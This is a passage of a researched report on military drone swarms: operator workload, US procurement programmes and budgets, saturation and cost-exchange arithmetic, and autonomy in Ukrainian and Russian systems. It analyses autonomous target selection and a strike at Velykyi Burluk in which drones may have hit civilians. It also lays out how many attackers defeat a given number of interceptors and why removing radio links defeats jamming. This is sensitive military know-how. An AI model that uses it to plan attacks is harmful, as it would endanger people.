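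The formula shows why one operator cannot command hundreds of drones individually. To manage 174 drones with ten seconds of attention each, the operator would need each one to work alone for 1,730 seconds, or almost 29 minutes, but an ordinary quadcopter's battery lasts about 20 minutes. Software can lengthen the neglect time by handling routine events. In Raytheon's system, for example, a drone with a low battery could call for a replacement and fly home without involving the commander.

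Commanding drones in groups makes a bigger difference. If one order takes 10 seconds and keeps a group of 17 drones busy for 90 seconds, one person can manage ten groups, or 170 drones. The size of each group hardly matters unless its members need individual attention, in which case it matters a great deal. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing a box by its corners. Without software to command them as a group, the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight.

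The formula also assumes that the machines do not all need help at once, but a strong wind affects every aircraft in a swarm. If it cuts the neglect time of each group from 90 seconds to 20, the operator can manage only three groups and must leave the other seven unattended. The number of drones a person can direct on a calm day is therefore a poor guide to how many they can control in an emergency. Hunt and colleagues likewise consider it impractical to set one maximum swarm size, because the limit varies with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

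### What the operator could know and stop

Raytheon's commander could point at a vehicle in virtual reality to see its type, equipment, battery level, current task and planned route, and whether its data were up to date. But checking 174 vehicles for ten seconds each would take 29 minutes, and by then the first readings would be long out of date. The positions were only approximate, and a vehicle behind a building might send nothing. The display could also show what a drone was doing without showing why it had chosen one route over another.

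The commander did not necessarily know in advance which drone would carry out an order. If the order was to search a building, the software could pick suitable vehicles nearby. The commander or operator chose the area, tactic and timing, but left the choice of machine and route to the software.

The vehicles also made some decisions about whom to treat as an enemy. In Raytheon's system, a drone matched a printed code to a list, and the match triggered its response, apparently without a request for approval each time. Northrop Grumman's design allowed a vehicle to break off its journey and engage a threat it could not escape. This leaves more to the machine than the Air Force says it will allow with its uncrewed fighters, for which it has promised that a human operator will decide every weapon release. It was harmless at Fort Campbell because the weapons were radio signals and the codes correctly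 identified the enemy. Real people carry no such codes, so OFFSET provides almost no evidence that a swarm could tell fighters from residents.

The limits included search areas, no-go zones and obstacles on a digital map, and they depended on that map being accurate. At Fort Campbell, Northrop Grumman's map was missing some trees, so the operator had to draw no-go zones around them by hand.

Raytheon's commander could cancel a group's task or order a single vehicle to stop or return, if the order got through. Northrop Grumman's commander could end the whole mission, and staff stood around the town to watch for danger. But the company's system depended on one program to send orders, and if that program failed, nobody could command the swarm. The engineers planned to run copies of the program on the vehicles, which would make the swarm more reliable but might also make it harder for its owner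 to shut down.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of human-swarm teaming focused on disaster response, warns that the operator nearest the system tends to get the blame unless an organisation explicitly assigns responsibility. The OFFSET experiments show why that could be unfair. An operator may have chosen a reasonable area and tactic, while an engineer wrote the rule that sent a drone to the wrong place.

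The experiments left a good record, largely because they took place on an instrumented range. A Navy laboratory's software logged which codes the vehicles found and where they flew, on a site with 136 small computers and more than eight kilometres of network cable. A battlefield would have no such equipment, so investigators would depend on whatever the operator's computer and the surviving drones had saved. A log of flight paths would not be enough. In the three-drone auction, it would show that A flew to the bridge, but investigators would need a record of the bids and the missing messages to work out why.

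## Buying low-cost drones in quantity: Replicator and its successor

A war would use up drones much faster than the last OFFSET experiment, where staff recovered and repaired the vehicles. An armed force that wants to fight with swarms therefore has to buy thousands of drones, and they have to be attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, launched the Replicator initiative, which aimed to put thousands of attritable systems in service by August 2025, mainly to counter China in the Pacific.

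### Hundreds instead of thousands

The Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the deadline, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The Pentagon does not seem to have published a count. In June 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that Replicator had made "enormous strides towards delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems. He claimed only progress towards delivery, though his wording could be mistaken for a claim to have met the target.

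Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* summarises the Wall Street Journal's findings on the causes of the delay. Officials had chosen some systems that were unfinished or existed only as concepts. Others were unreliable, or too expensive or too slow to make in the numbers needed. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command attacks by large numbers of different drones. Without such software, a commander with five types of drone may need five sets of controls, and drones of different types cannot divide tasks among themselves.

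Tests in the summer of 2025 went badly too. A software fault led to a collision between autonomous boats off California, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which ran Replicator, paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, a software supplier to the programme. In Alaska, drone prototypes failed to launch, missed their targets or crashed. Tests are meant to expose such faults, but these appeared just as Replicator was due to finish.

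Replicator had no budget line of its own. The Pentagon requested $1 billion for it over fiscal 2024 and 2025 and asked to move another $300 million from existing programmes. Lawmakers complained that they could not see what the drones would cost over their lifetimes. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of military spending, told Responsible Statecraft that the delays were "totally predictable". He thinks the important question is how to test new technology adequately before buying it in bulk.

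### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and gave its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of US Special Operations Command. Replicator's second phase, for defence against drones, went instead to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which announced its first purchase in January 2026.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, insisted in Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* that Replicator was continuing under another name. His command was testing the idea in simulations and live exercises, and held the exercises outside the western Pacific to keep them secret. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the group was concentrating on larger one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact.

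A parallel programme called Drone Dominance buys small drones. Its manager, Travis Metz, described the selection process at a hearing in March 2026, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). Twenty-five companies brought drones to Fort Benning, where military operators flew and scored them. Metz said the winners would share orders for 30,000 drones, and three more rounds would follow with larger orders, lower prices and harder tests. Companies can win only with drones they have already built, which corrects one of Replicator's worst mistakes.

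DAWG has also worked on the missing command software. In January 2026 it launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Defense Innovation Unit and the Navy, offering up to $100 million for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet. The operator would state the desired effect, limits, timing and priorities in plain language. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, companies face live tests of increasing difficulty and are eliminated if they fail a round. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends.

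In August, the Texas company NODA AI (2026) announced a $100 million contract for similar software. It is unclear whether the contract came out of the challenge. The company claims that its software works with unmodified drones from many makers, and that missions continue in line with the commander's intent when communications fail, but it gave no test results. If missions do continue without communications, a fleet may carry on after its commander has changed their mind.

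### The $54.6 billion request

DAWG received $225.9 million in the fiscal 2026 budget. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much. Only $1 billion of this was in the base budget, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority.

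The comparison with the previous year exaggerates the growth somewhat. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose (*Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*) that the $53.6 billion would cover "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, and that the group could take up to five years to spend it. Spread evenly over five years, that is $10.7 billion a year. The longer period also suited the group, which had too few lawyers and contracting officers to commit that much in a year.

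In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to paying for lasting needs with one-time money. It noted that the department had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress passed them, and argued that manufacturers need steady annual budgets before they will invest in production. This argument applies especially to attritable drones, which a force expects to lose and must keep replacing.

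By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the fiscal 2027 request. The House Appropriations Committee had proposed $1 billion for the group, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposed an additional $3 billion. Even if the Senate's money were added to the $1 billion in the base request, the total would be about 7 percent of what the administration wanted.

A stopgap law was funding the government at roughly fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that reconciliation appeared to have hit a dead end. As a fallback, the Pentagon was willing in June to consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending, according to Smith's *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*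 (2026).

### The arithmetic of saturation

The military case for buying so many drones rests on saturation, which means attacking with more weapons than a defence can engage. Suppose 50 drones attack a base with 20 interceptors, each sent after a different drone. Even if every interceptor hit, 30 drones would get through. If each hits with probability 0.8, the defenders stop an average of 20 × 0.8 = 16 drones, and 34 get through. Chance changes this result little, and between 32 and 36 drones will get through about five times in six.

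The defenders therefore need more interceptors as well as better ones. With 50, one for each drone, about 10 drones get through. With 100, two for each drone, the number falls to 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2. The defenders can do as well with about 60 if they fire once at every drone, see which ones survive and fire again at those. But that takes time, and drones that arrive together leave little of it. Arriving together is one of the main advantages coordination gives a swarm, although drones on preset routes can do it with just a timetable.

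Drone failures weaken such an attack by more than the failure rate. If 30 percent of the 50 drones fail on the way, 35 arrive. The defenders still stop 16, so 19 get through instead of 34, a drop of 44 percent. Replicator's technical faults therefore mattered even for expendable drones.

### What each side pays

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told Task & Purpose that "$100,000 drones" were destroying radars worth several million dollars. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon has made "winning the cost exchange" part of the planned command's mission.

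Whether a defender loses this exchange depends on the price of an interceptor. At a hit probability of 0.8, stopping one drone takes 1.25 interceptors on average, so the defender and attacker spend the same amount per drone stopped when an interceptor costs 80 percent as much as a drone.

| Drone | Price | Price of 50 | Break-even price of one interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest Ukrainian attack drones | $300 | $15,000 | $240 |
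| Small drones under Drone Dominance | About $3,700 | About $183,000 | About $2,900 |
| Switchblade 600 | At least $100,000 | At least $5 million | At least $80,000 |

The first and last prices come from Responsible Statecraft. The middle one is an average, the $1.1 billion that Metz's programme has committed divided by the 300,000 drones that the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, expected. An anti-aircraft missile costs far more than any of these break-even prices.

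A drone's price is a poor guide to whether a particular shot at it is worth taking. Suppose a $100,000 drone has an even chance of destroying a $5 million radar. Ignoring the drone would cost the defender $2.5 million on average, and an interceptor that works 80 percent of the time would save $2 million of that. Firing a $1 million missile is then sensible, even though it costs ten times as much as the drone. But an attacker who can keep making drones may exhaust the defender's missiles or money.

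Defenders have several options, including buying cheaper interceptors, even inaccurate ones. Suppose a new model costs a tenth as much as the old one and hits only 40 percent of the time. The money for 20 old interceptors buys 200 new ones, or four for each of the 50 drones. Each drone then has a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, of getting through, so only six or seven do on average. The base would have to launch and guide 200 interceptors at once, which is itself a swarm-control problem. The Senate bill would add $220 million for Coyotes, small uncrewed aircraft that the Army and Navy use against drones.

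Jamming costs almost nothing per drone and can affect all of them at once. If it diverts 30 of the 50, the original 20 interceptors can stop all but about four of the remaining 20. But jamming works only against drones that depend on a radio link or satellite navigation. An attacker can respond by letting the drones navigate and find targets by themselves, which also leaves the operator with no way to stop them.

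Guns fire cheap ammunition but have a short range. Drones flying at 50 metres per second cross the last two kilometres in 40 seconds, so a gun that needs five seconds for each drone can engage eight. Several guns may protect one airfield well, but a country cannot put them around everything it values.

Distance also raises the attacker's costs. The $300 drones in the table fly short distances with small charges, so it isn't fair to compare their price with that of the Switchblade 600, which flies farther and carries more. A drone for the Pacific needs still more fuel and a bigger airframe. As the drone's price rises, a defender can more easily justify the price of an interceptor to stop it. Even without the added range, American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones, according to Wicker.

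Paparo thinks the exchange favours the side defending territory. An invader has to bring ships and troops within reach of cheap drones, while the defender only has to deny the invader control of the sea and air. On this view, the 50 drones in the example would belong to the defender, and an invasion fleet would take the place of the base.

### Reviewing software that keeps changing

Defense One reports that some in Congress fear the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is not equipped for thousands of machines, because keeping a human in the loop for all of them becomes "a mathematical impossibility". That many machines could not all have a human in the loop, but the directive's standard of human judgment does not require one, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes.

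The review process presents a harder problem because it suits a missile whose software rarely changes, while a drone may need new software every few weeks as the enemy changes its jamming or camouflage. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

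A software update can also change what kind of weapon a drone is. The Pentagon has chosen Shield AI to integrate its Hivemind autonomy software into LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed-136 that US forces first used in combat in the Iran war. If such a drone only flies to coordinates that a person has entered, it does not select its own target. A later version of such software could let it choose among targets, with no visible change to the airframe. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that officials still apply the directive to the individual drone, although the software that coordinates a fleet may be what assigns the targets. An update to that software could change what the whole fleet attacks, even if the drones themselves stay the same.

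If every update needed 3,000 failure-free trials, as the simulated swarm did, an update every two weeks would require 78,000 trials a year for one type of drone. Testers can run that many in simulation but hardly in flight. Mixed fleets add to the work because a fleet with five types of drone, each running any of three versions, has 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations.

A software fault can also disable many more drones at once than a mechanical one. If 5,000 drones each have a one in a thousand chance of a broken part on a given day, about five will fail that day. But if all 5,000 have the same faulty update, they may all fail together when they meet the condition that triggers the fault.

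Engineers can reduce the danger by sending an update to a few machines first, keeping the old version ready, and separating the software into parts so that a change to target recognition triggers a full review while a change to the battery display does not. These methods work best when machines come back with data about what went wrong, and one-way attack drones do not come back.

The closest thing to a Pentagon answer is the Senate testimony of DAWG's director, *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (Marks, 2026). Marks said that operators and engineers work side by side, and that hand-picked experts were "stress-testing the technology to define its operational limits". This will probably expose practical faults faster than a document review in Washington would. But his statement does not explain what happens to those limits when the software changes, or which changes need fresh approval.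 Metz said soldiers would score the small drones on ease of use and lethality, but a drone could do well on both and still mistake a farmer's truck for a military one.

### Who accepts a drone as fit for use

In October 2026 DAWG became part of a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare, which is also under Special Operations Command, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. The Pentagon wants the planned Autonomous Warfare Command to be operating by 1 October 2027.

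Until then, several bodies share the decision to put a drone into service. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a small Pentagon office under Owen West handles development and developmental testing, the task force handles operational testing and deployment, and the armed services do most of the buying. Senior officials approve the weapons that the directive covers. The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly who accepts a new software version for a whole fleet.

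The task force will therefore help decide whether the machines it deploys are ready. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would give a new robotics command authority over its own operational tests. Testers who know the job will ask better questions, but a command created to field drones quickly has a reason to pass the drones it tests. The Air Force had the same conflict of interest when it scored its own planning tools.

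Acceptance means little unless it specifies the software version, tasks and conditions tested. Otherwise, an approval given in March may cover a drone that behaves quite differently in June. Unlike an operator, an institution can also ground a fleet, withdraw a software version or suspend a supplier, as the Defense Innovation Unit did after the boats collided. To withdraw a version, the institution needs to know which drones are running it and be able to reach them, including any packed in containers near a front line.

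Until the end of 2029, Congress requires an annual report on the autonomous weapons that the United States approves and deploys. It also requires notice within 30 days of any change to the directive. The reports could give lawmakers a better record than they had for Replicator, whose numbers and costs remain uncertain. Investigators of a mistaken strike would also need to know which software version each drone carried, which tests that version had passed and which official had accepted it. Because a one-way drone destroys its own computer, the unit would have to save a record of the software version before launch.

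## Drone swarms in combat and in army trials

Small groups of cooperating drones have been used in combat, and several armies are testing their own. Most public information about them comes from the companies that sell them or from an enemy who has examined the wreckage, so it is less reliable than the measurements from OFFSET.

The word "swarm" can describe very different divisions of labour between people and software. Four functions need separating:

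- Route finding: getting to an area and moving around in it.
- Sharing out targets: settling which drone attacks what. The simplest form is deconfliction, which stops two drones from going for the same target.
- Recognising targets: telling a tank from a tractor.
- Deciding to strike: committing a weapon to a target.

Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile has had deconfliction for more than 20 years, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article from The Economist in The Straits Times. In a salvo, the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on.

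The same article credits Israel with the first use of a drone swarm in combat. Israeli forces used the swarm in Gaza in 2021 to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. It is unclear how the drones communicated, so the case shows little about how much they coordinated.

### Ukraine's teams of three

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that lets drones of different types work together. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, relays an account by Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, of a night attack by three drones on a Russian position. The operator marks an area to search and orders the attack once the drones have found a target. One drone scouts, identifies the target and plots a route. The other two, large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs along a trench,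 choose the exact moment of release. According to The Decoder, they also decide between themselves which one attacks.

The most useful check on the company's claims comes from a Ukrainian officer who has used the software. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that his unit had used it more than a hundred times in a year, mostly with three drones. Other units had used up to eight, and tests had involved up to 25. The company's numbers are much larger. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a maximum of 690 drones per swarm, 230 times the usual three.

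Swarmer's mission counts also need to be interpreted carefully. Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that front-line users had used the software in more than 70,000 operations. A month later, Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) reported over 82,000 combat missions. One unit flying a hundred missions a year would need 820 years to reach that total. The counts therefore probably include many flights by single drones, or flights that used only part of the software.

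The officer also said that a mission takes three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of nine. With three drones, that is one person per drone instead of three. But Kupriienko said the main limit on numbers was physical preparation, because each drone needs a team, so the crew of three may not include everyone who prepares the drones.

Pasika, from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, automates less. Sine began with a navigation module for drones and told TNW (2025) that it planned to add coordinated flight. With Pasika, drones navigate on their own to an area the operator has chosen and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator identifies targets and orders them to strike.

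Having drones circle until they are needed saves the operator a lot of time. Suppose a drone needs ten minutes to reach the front and one minute to attack. A pilot who steers each drone all the way needs 110 minutes for ten attacks, but only ten minutes if ten drones are already circling. An operator from Ukraine's National Guard told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones, but he gave no figures.

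In an interview reposted by MEXC, Sine's founders called Pasika a "human-centered coordination layer". They insist that it is neither an autonomous swarm nor an AI controller. Their account is more credible than most makers' descriptions because a company trying to sell drone software has little reason to understate what the software does.

### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone that carries a warhead of about three kilograms and destroys itself on impact. Russia first used it in combat in February 2025. By mid-May Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered drones. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports his findings alongside those of Ukraine's military intelligence.

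Ukrainian intelligence considers the key feature of Russia's V2U drone to be its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2U apparently navigates without satellites by comparing its camera images with stored images of the ground, and a laser measures its height. It looks for targets that match stored pictures of tanks, artillery, rocket launchers and air defences, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*.

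Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour. According to The Economist, the colours set an order of priority, so a red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red one's target.

This works without radio but depends on every drone keeping the one ahead in sight. For example, red, orange and yellow drones might be assigned a rocket launcher, a radar and a truck, in that order. If smoke hides the red drone just before it hits the launcher, the orange drone wrongly treats the red one as gone and heads for the launcher too. The yellow drone then moves up to the radar, and nothing attacks the truck.

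CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* more cautiously suggests that the colours may help drones recognise one another in groups of six or seven, and says that this is an inference from images and observed behaviour. The priority order is therefore plausible but not established.

Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's head of electronic and cyber warfare, denies that Russia has drone swarms. He told Janes in July 2026 that Russian forces "have not realised this capability yet" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*). He added that swarm software existed but was "not combat proven yet", a judgement that would also cover Swarmer's software. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Pavlenko counts only drones that software coordinates to strike a target without an operator's involvement. Swarmer's teams do not meet this definition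 because an operator orders each attack. The V2U would meet it if the reports about its groups are right, so he and CSIS disagree about the facts in that case.

### The strike at Velykyi Burluk

The best-documented case in which a drone swarm may have misidentified its targets occurred in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven Russian V2U drones detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and dived at them. CSIS adds that the drones had abandoned a planned mission, but it doesn't explain how anyone outside the Russian forces knew the plan.

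Assuming the targets were civilian and the drones chose them, Long War Journal offers two explanations. The software may have been unable to tell civilian targets from military ones. Or its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets, because soldiers on both sides often drive them. In the second case, the strike would result from a human decision about whom to endanger rather than a software error.

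Another possibility is that a person chose the targets. V2Us captured in June and July 2025 still contained mobile-phone modems, and Long War Journal notes that a pilot could fly the drone by hand over such a connection. CSIS found that only those captured in October and November had no modem or other external link. A Russian operator may therefore have been watching or steering during the May strike, which makes it weaker evidence that the drones made the decision themselves.

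Neither Long War Journal nor CSIS mentions an inquiry into the strike. Ukrainian specialists have recovered software from captured drones, so some evidence may exist. If the recognition program has a category for ordinary cars and the drone is allowed to attack anything in that category, its developers accepted the danger in advance. Connection records from the Ukrainian mobile network could help show whether anyone was in contact with the seven drones.

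### Trials and demonstrations elsewhere

The British Army has a test bed of eight drones and wants to learn how swarms could support tasks near the front, such as reconnaissance. Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, tested two systems for the test bed, one from Saab's BlueBear and one from a group of companies led by Applied Intuition. By September 2026 soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments, and the Army plans more trials in 2026 and 2027. Dstl calls the trials a success but gives no measure of how the drones performed. The government's plans go far beyond the test bed, and Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) lists £5 billion for military drones in a four-year spending plan.

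Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone went further in one respect, choosing its own target and bombing it successfully while relying on a map drawn by a human. Only one drone was involved, so the strike is evidence about choosing targets but not about cooperation between drones. The map limits where the drone may strike but does not help it identify what it finds there.

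In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video of small drones hitting several targets in quick succession using Nemyx, software from the company Auterion. The Economist reported that the operator selects a target and the software does the rest. Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, says that the drones attack in order of priority and that another takes over if one is lost. Auterion and a Ukrainian partner plan to supply Ukraine with thousands of drones that can run Nemyx (Rozouvan, 2026, *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability*).

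Claims about Chinese swarms often concern a possible invasion of Taiwan. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, warns that some of these claims draw on light shows, which are entirely pre-programmed. Each drone in a show follows its own timed path, so thousands can form a picture in the sky without finding a route, dividing up a task or recognising anything. Footage of many drones flying in formation is therefore weak evidence of a military swarm.

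Announcements about drone swarms can be misleading. From 2021, the Russian company Kronshtadt promoted a system in which a large uncrewed aircraft would direct up to ten smaller ones, and the drones would take over one another's tasks. CSIS found no verifiable evidence that any such system had entered service, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

### Which functions are automated

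| System | Route finding | Sharing out targets | Recognising targets | Deciding to strike | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Gaza 2021 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Press |
| Swarmer | Software | Software | Software and operator | Operator orders, software times the release | Maker, one officer |
| Pasika | Software | Apparently the operator | Operator | Operator | Maker, one user |
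| V2U without a modem | Software | Probably software | Software | Software | Ukrainian intelligence, outside analysts |
| Nemyx | Software | Software | Operator selects, software locks on | Operator | Maker, Pentagon video |
| British test bed | Apparently software | Unclear | Unclear | Not part of the published trials | Government laboratory |
| Swedish drone | Unclear | None, as it was alone | Software | Apparently software | Press |

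Software finds the route in every system whose workings are reasonably clear, but the systems differ much more in how targets are recognised. Pasika's operator identifies each target, whereas nobody can check what a V2U has found if it has no modem.

Swarmer lies somewhere between them. Kupriienko said its scout drone identifies the target, but The Economist wrote that the operator uses the scout to find one. If the software marks a target on the video and the operator only has to approve it, automation bias is a risk.

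### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

A jammer drowns out a drone's radio link with noise on the same frequencies. It works best at the end of an attack, because the drone is far from its operator and close to the jammer, which is usually near whatever it protects. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. For example, an operator might be five kilometres from the target, with a jammer of equal power beside the target. When the drone is one kilometre from the target, the jamming is 4² = 16 times as strong as the operator's signal. At 100 metres, it is 49² = 2,401 times as strong.

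Designers therefore automate the final approach to the target first. With Russia's Molniya, a cheap attack drone made largely of foam and plywood, the operator finds a target and locks the drone onto it. Software then follows that patch of the camera image and corrects the flight path, so the attack continues even if the link to the operator fails. CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025, and found that every mass-produced version of the drone has basic functions of this kind.

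Ukrainian drones hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and AI could raise that to 80 percent, according to an older estimate in GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones*. If one hit is enough and each attempt is independent, a unit needs five drones for at least a 90 percent chance of success at a hit rate of 40 percent, but only two at 80 percent. By June 2025 both sides were racing to build drones that use AI, and a main reason was to avoid jamming, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

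If jamming cuts the link 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the operator cannot cancel the attack during the last 25 seconds. In that time, an ambulance could reach the target or the target's crew could surrender. The Molniya's software would not detect either change, because it tracks contrast and movement without identifying the type of object. If a civilian car passed close to the target, the software might follow the car instead.

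Without a modem, the same problem lasts for the whole flight. A V2U that flies 60 kilometres at an assumed 25 metres per second cannot be recalled for 40 minutes. Removing the modem makes the drone hard for Ukrainian forces to stop, because it removes the signal they could jam, but it also leaves Russian forces with no way to stop the drone themselves.

Some drones resist jamming without automation by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the operator's commands and cannot be jammed. The operator can then cancel the attack until the last moment, as long as the cable holds. But the cable adds weight and reduces payload and endurance, which is why the Molniya's makers chose software. A drone could also abandon its attack when the link fails, but jamming would then prevent the attack, as it would with the US Air Force's uncrewed fighters.

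### How near this is to the 2016 vision

The Defense Science Board imagined swarms of hundreds or thousands of simple machines. The swarms in Ukraine are tiny by comparison. RUSI found that swarms had not been used "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields, and it prefers the term "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" for current technology.

Larger attacks have taken place, but the drones in them did not necessarily coordinate. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 quadcopters from trucks parked near Russian air bases. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that human operators piloted them remotely, with some help from onboard software, and that the drones did not communicate with each other. In March 2026, Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Economist guessed that swarms "may have played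 a role". Russia often launches hundreds of long-range drones, but Pavlenko said that they do not arrive together, which gives the defenders time to react.

Others see the teams of three as an early step towards larger swarms. Analysts cited by The Decoder called Swarmer's missions the first consistent use of swarm technology in combat. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away, mainly because of the radio networks that drones use to share data. If every drone reports its position once a second and every other drone relays each report once, three drones make 9 transmissions a second, 25 make 625 and 100 make 10,000. Better software can remove most of the relaying, and RUSI reports that these networks are becoming more efficient.

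But if Kupriienko is right about physical preparation, better radios will not be enough. Each of twenty drones still needs a charged battery and a load of bombs, and the people preparing them near the front line are targets themselves. The people who placed and repaired the OFFSET vehicles did similar work in safety.

The combat evidence so far supports the modest description. Swarms of tens of drones look likely next, since companies have already tested 25, but swarms of hundreds of cooperating drones remain a prediction. Even if these larger swarms are built, they may not resemble what the Board had in mind. Swarmer's drones depend on constant communication, and the V2U can operate without radio but carries a powerful Nvidia computer and is not a simple machine. Drones also don't need to be in a large swarm to choose their own targets, since the V2U apparently does so in groups of seven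 or fewer.

### Delegation in the Ukrainian teams

A Swarmer crew lets software plan the route, divide the work and decide the moment of release. The operator chooses the area and gives the order to attack. Commanders approve the mission, and programmers decide what the scout drone will mark as a target. Pasika's operator delegates less, and so can more plausibly be said to have chosen each target personally.

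The main limits are the search area and the requirement for an order. Both protect civilians only if the operator knows who is in the area. A trench on the front line is a fairly safe target, because few civilians remain there and the drones attack a position instead of hunting for people. The same software would need much better recognition if it were used over a town, and neither Swarmer nor the Ukrainian forces appear to have published an error rate for it.

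The operator can apparently abort a mission after ordering it, but only while the link to the drones works and before they release their bombs. Because the drones choose when to drop them, an operator who sees someone in the trench raise a white flag may not know whether they have five seconds or fifty to stop the attack.

Swarmer's mission counts imply that somebody keeps at least a tally, but no public account describes what the software records. Unlike a one-way drone, a bomber that returns can bring back a full log. To judge a mistaken attack, investigators would need the scout's video from the moment of the order, the boundaries of the search area, and the messages between the two bombers that determined which would attack and when.

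## Detecting intrusions across networks of sensors and devices

Unlike a crew's drones, the cameras, routers, thermostats and vehicles that make up most of the Internet of Things belong to other people. An enemy who takes control of them can use them to spy or attack. Intrusion detection means finding signs that someone has taken control of a device or network without permission. In 2016 the Defense Science Board proposed doing this by watching bulk internet traffic, without access to the devices.

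The Board's reason was that owners can seldom see the problem. Makers hide a device's inner workings and offer few settings, so a hijacked camera usually looks like any other. The Board cited a Hewlett-Packard study that found exploitable weaknesses in 70 percent of the most common devices. The Pentagon bought many such devices, and its more than three million service members and employees had their own.

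The Board wanted software that would notice when someone activated a great many hijacked devices together, rather than a system that could identify each one. The proposed contests would begin with a "noisy" attack and plenty of sensors, then move to stealthier attacks and fewer sensors. DARPA does not seem to have held the contests, but it did pay for related research, including a programme that went well beyond detection.

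### What an outside observer can see

Internet providers and security companies already used several methods to spot large attacks, and the Board thought that new ones could build on them. Four of these methods rely on different traces in the traffic:

| Signal | What observers record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing changes | Announcements of which addresses each network can reach | Traffic diverted through the wrong network, or a network that drops out during an attack | Attacks that leave the routes alone |
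| Traffic to unused addresses | Messages sent to addresses that no device uses | Infected devices searching at random for new victims | Devices that contact only chosen targets |
| Name lookups | The site names that devices look up and the addresses they receive | Many devices contacting the same new control server | Devices that take orders from one another |
| Flow volumes | Who exchanged how much data with whom, and when, but not the content | A camera that suddenly sends data to thousands of strangers | Slow attacks that resemble ordinary use |

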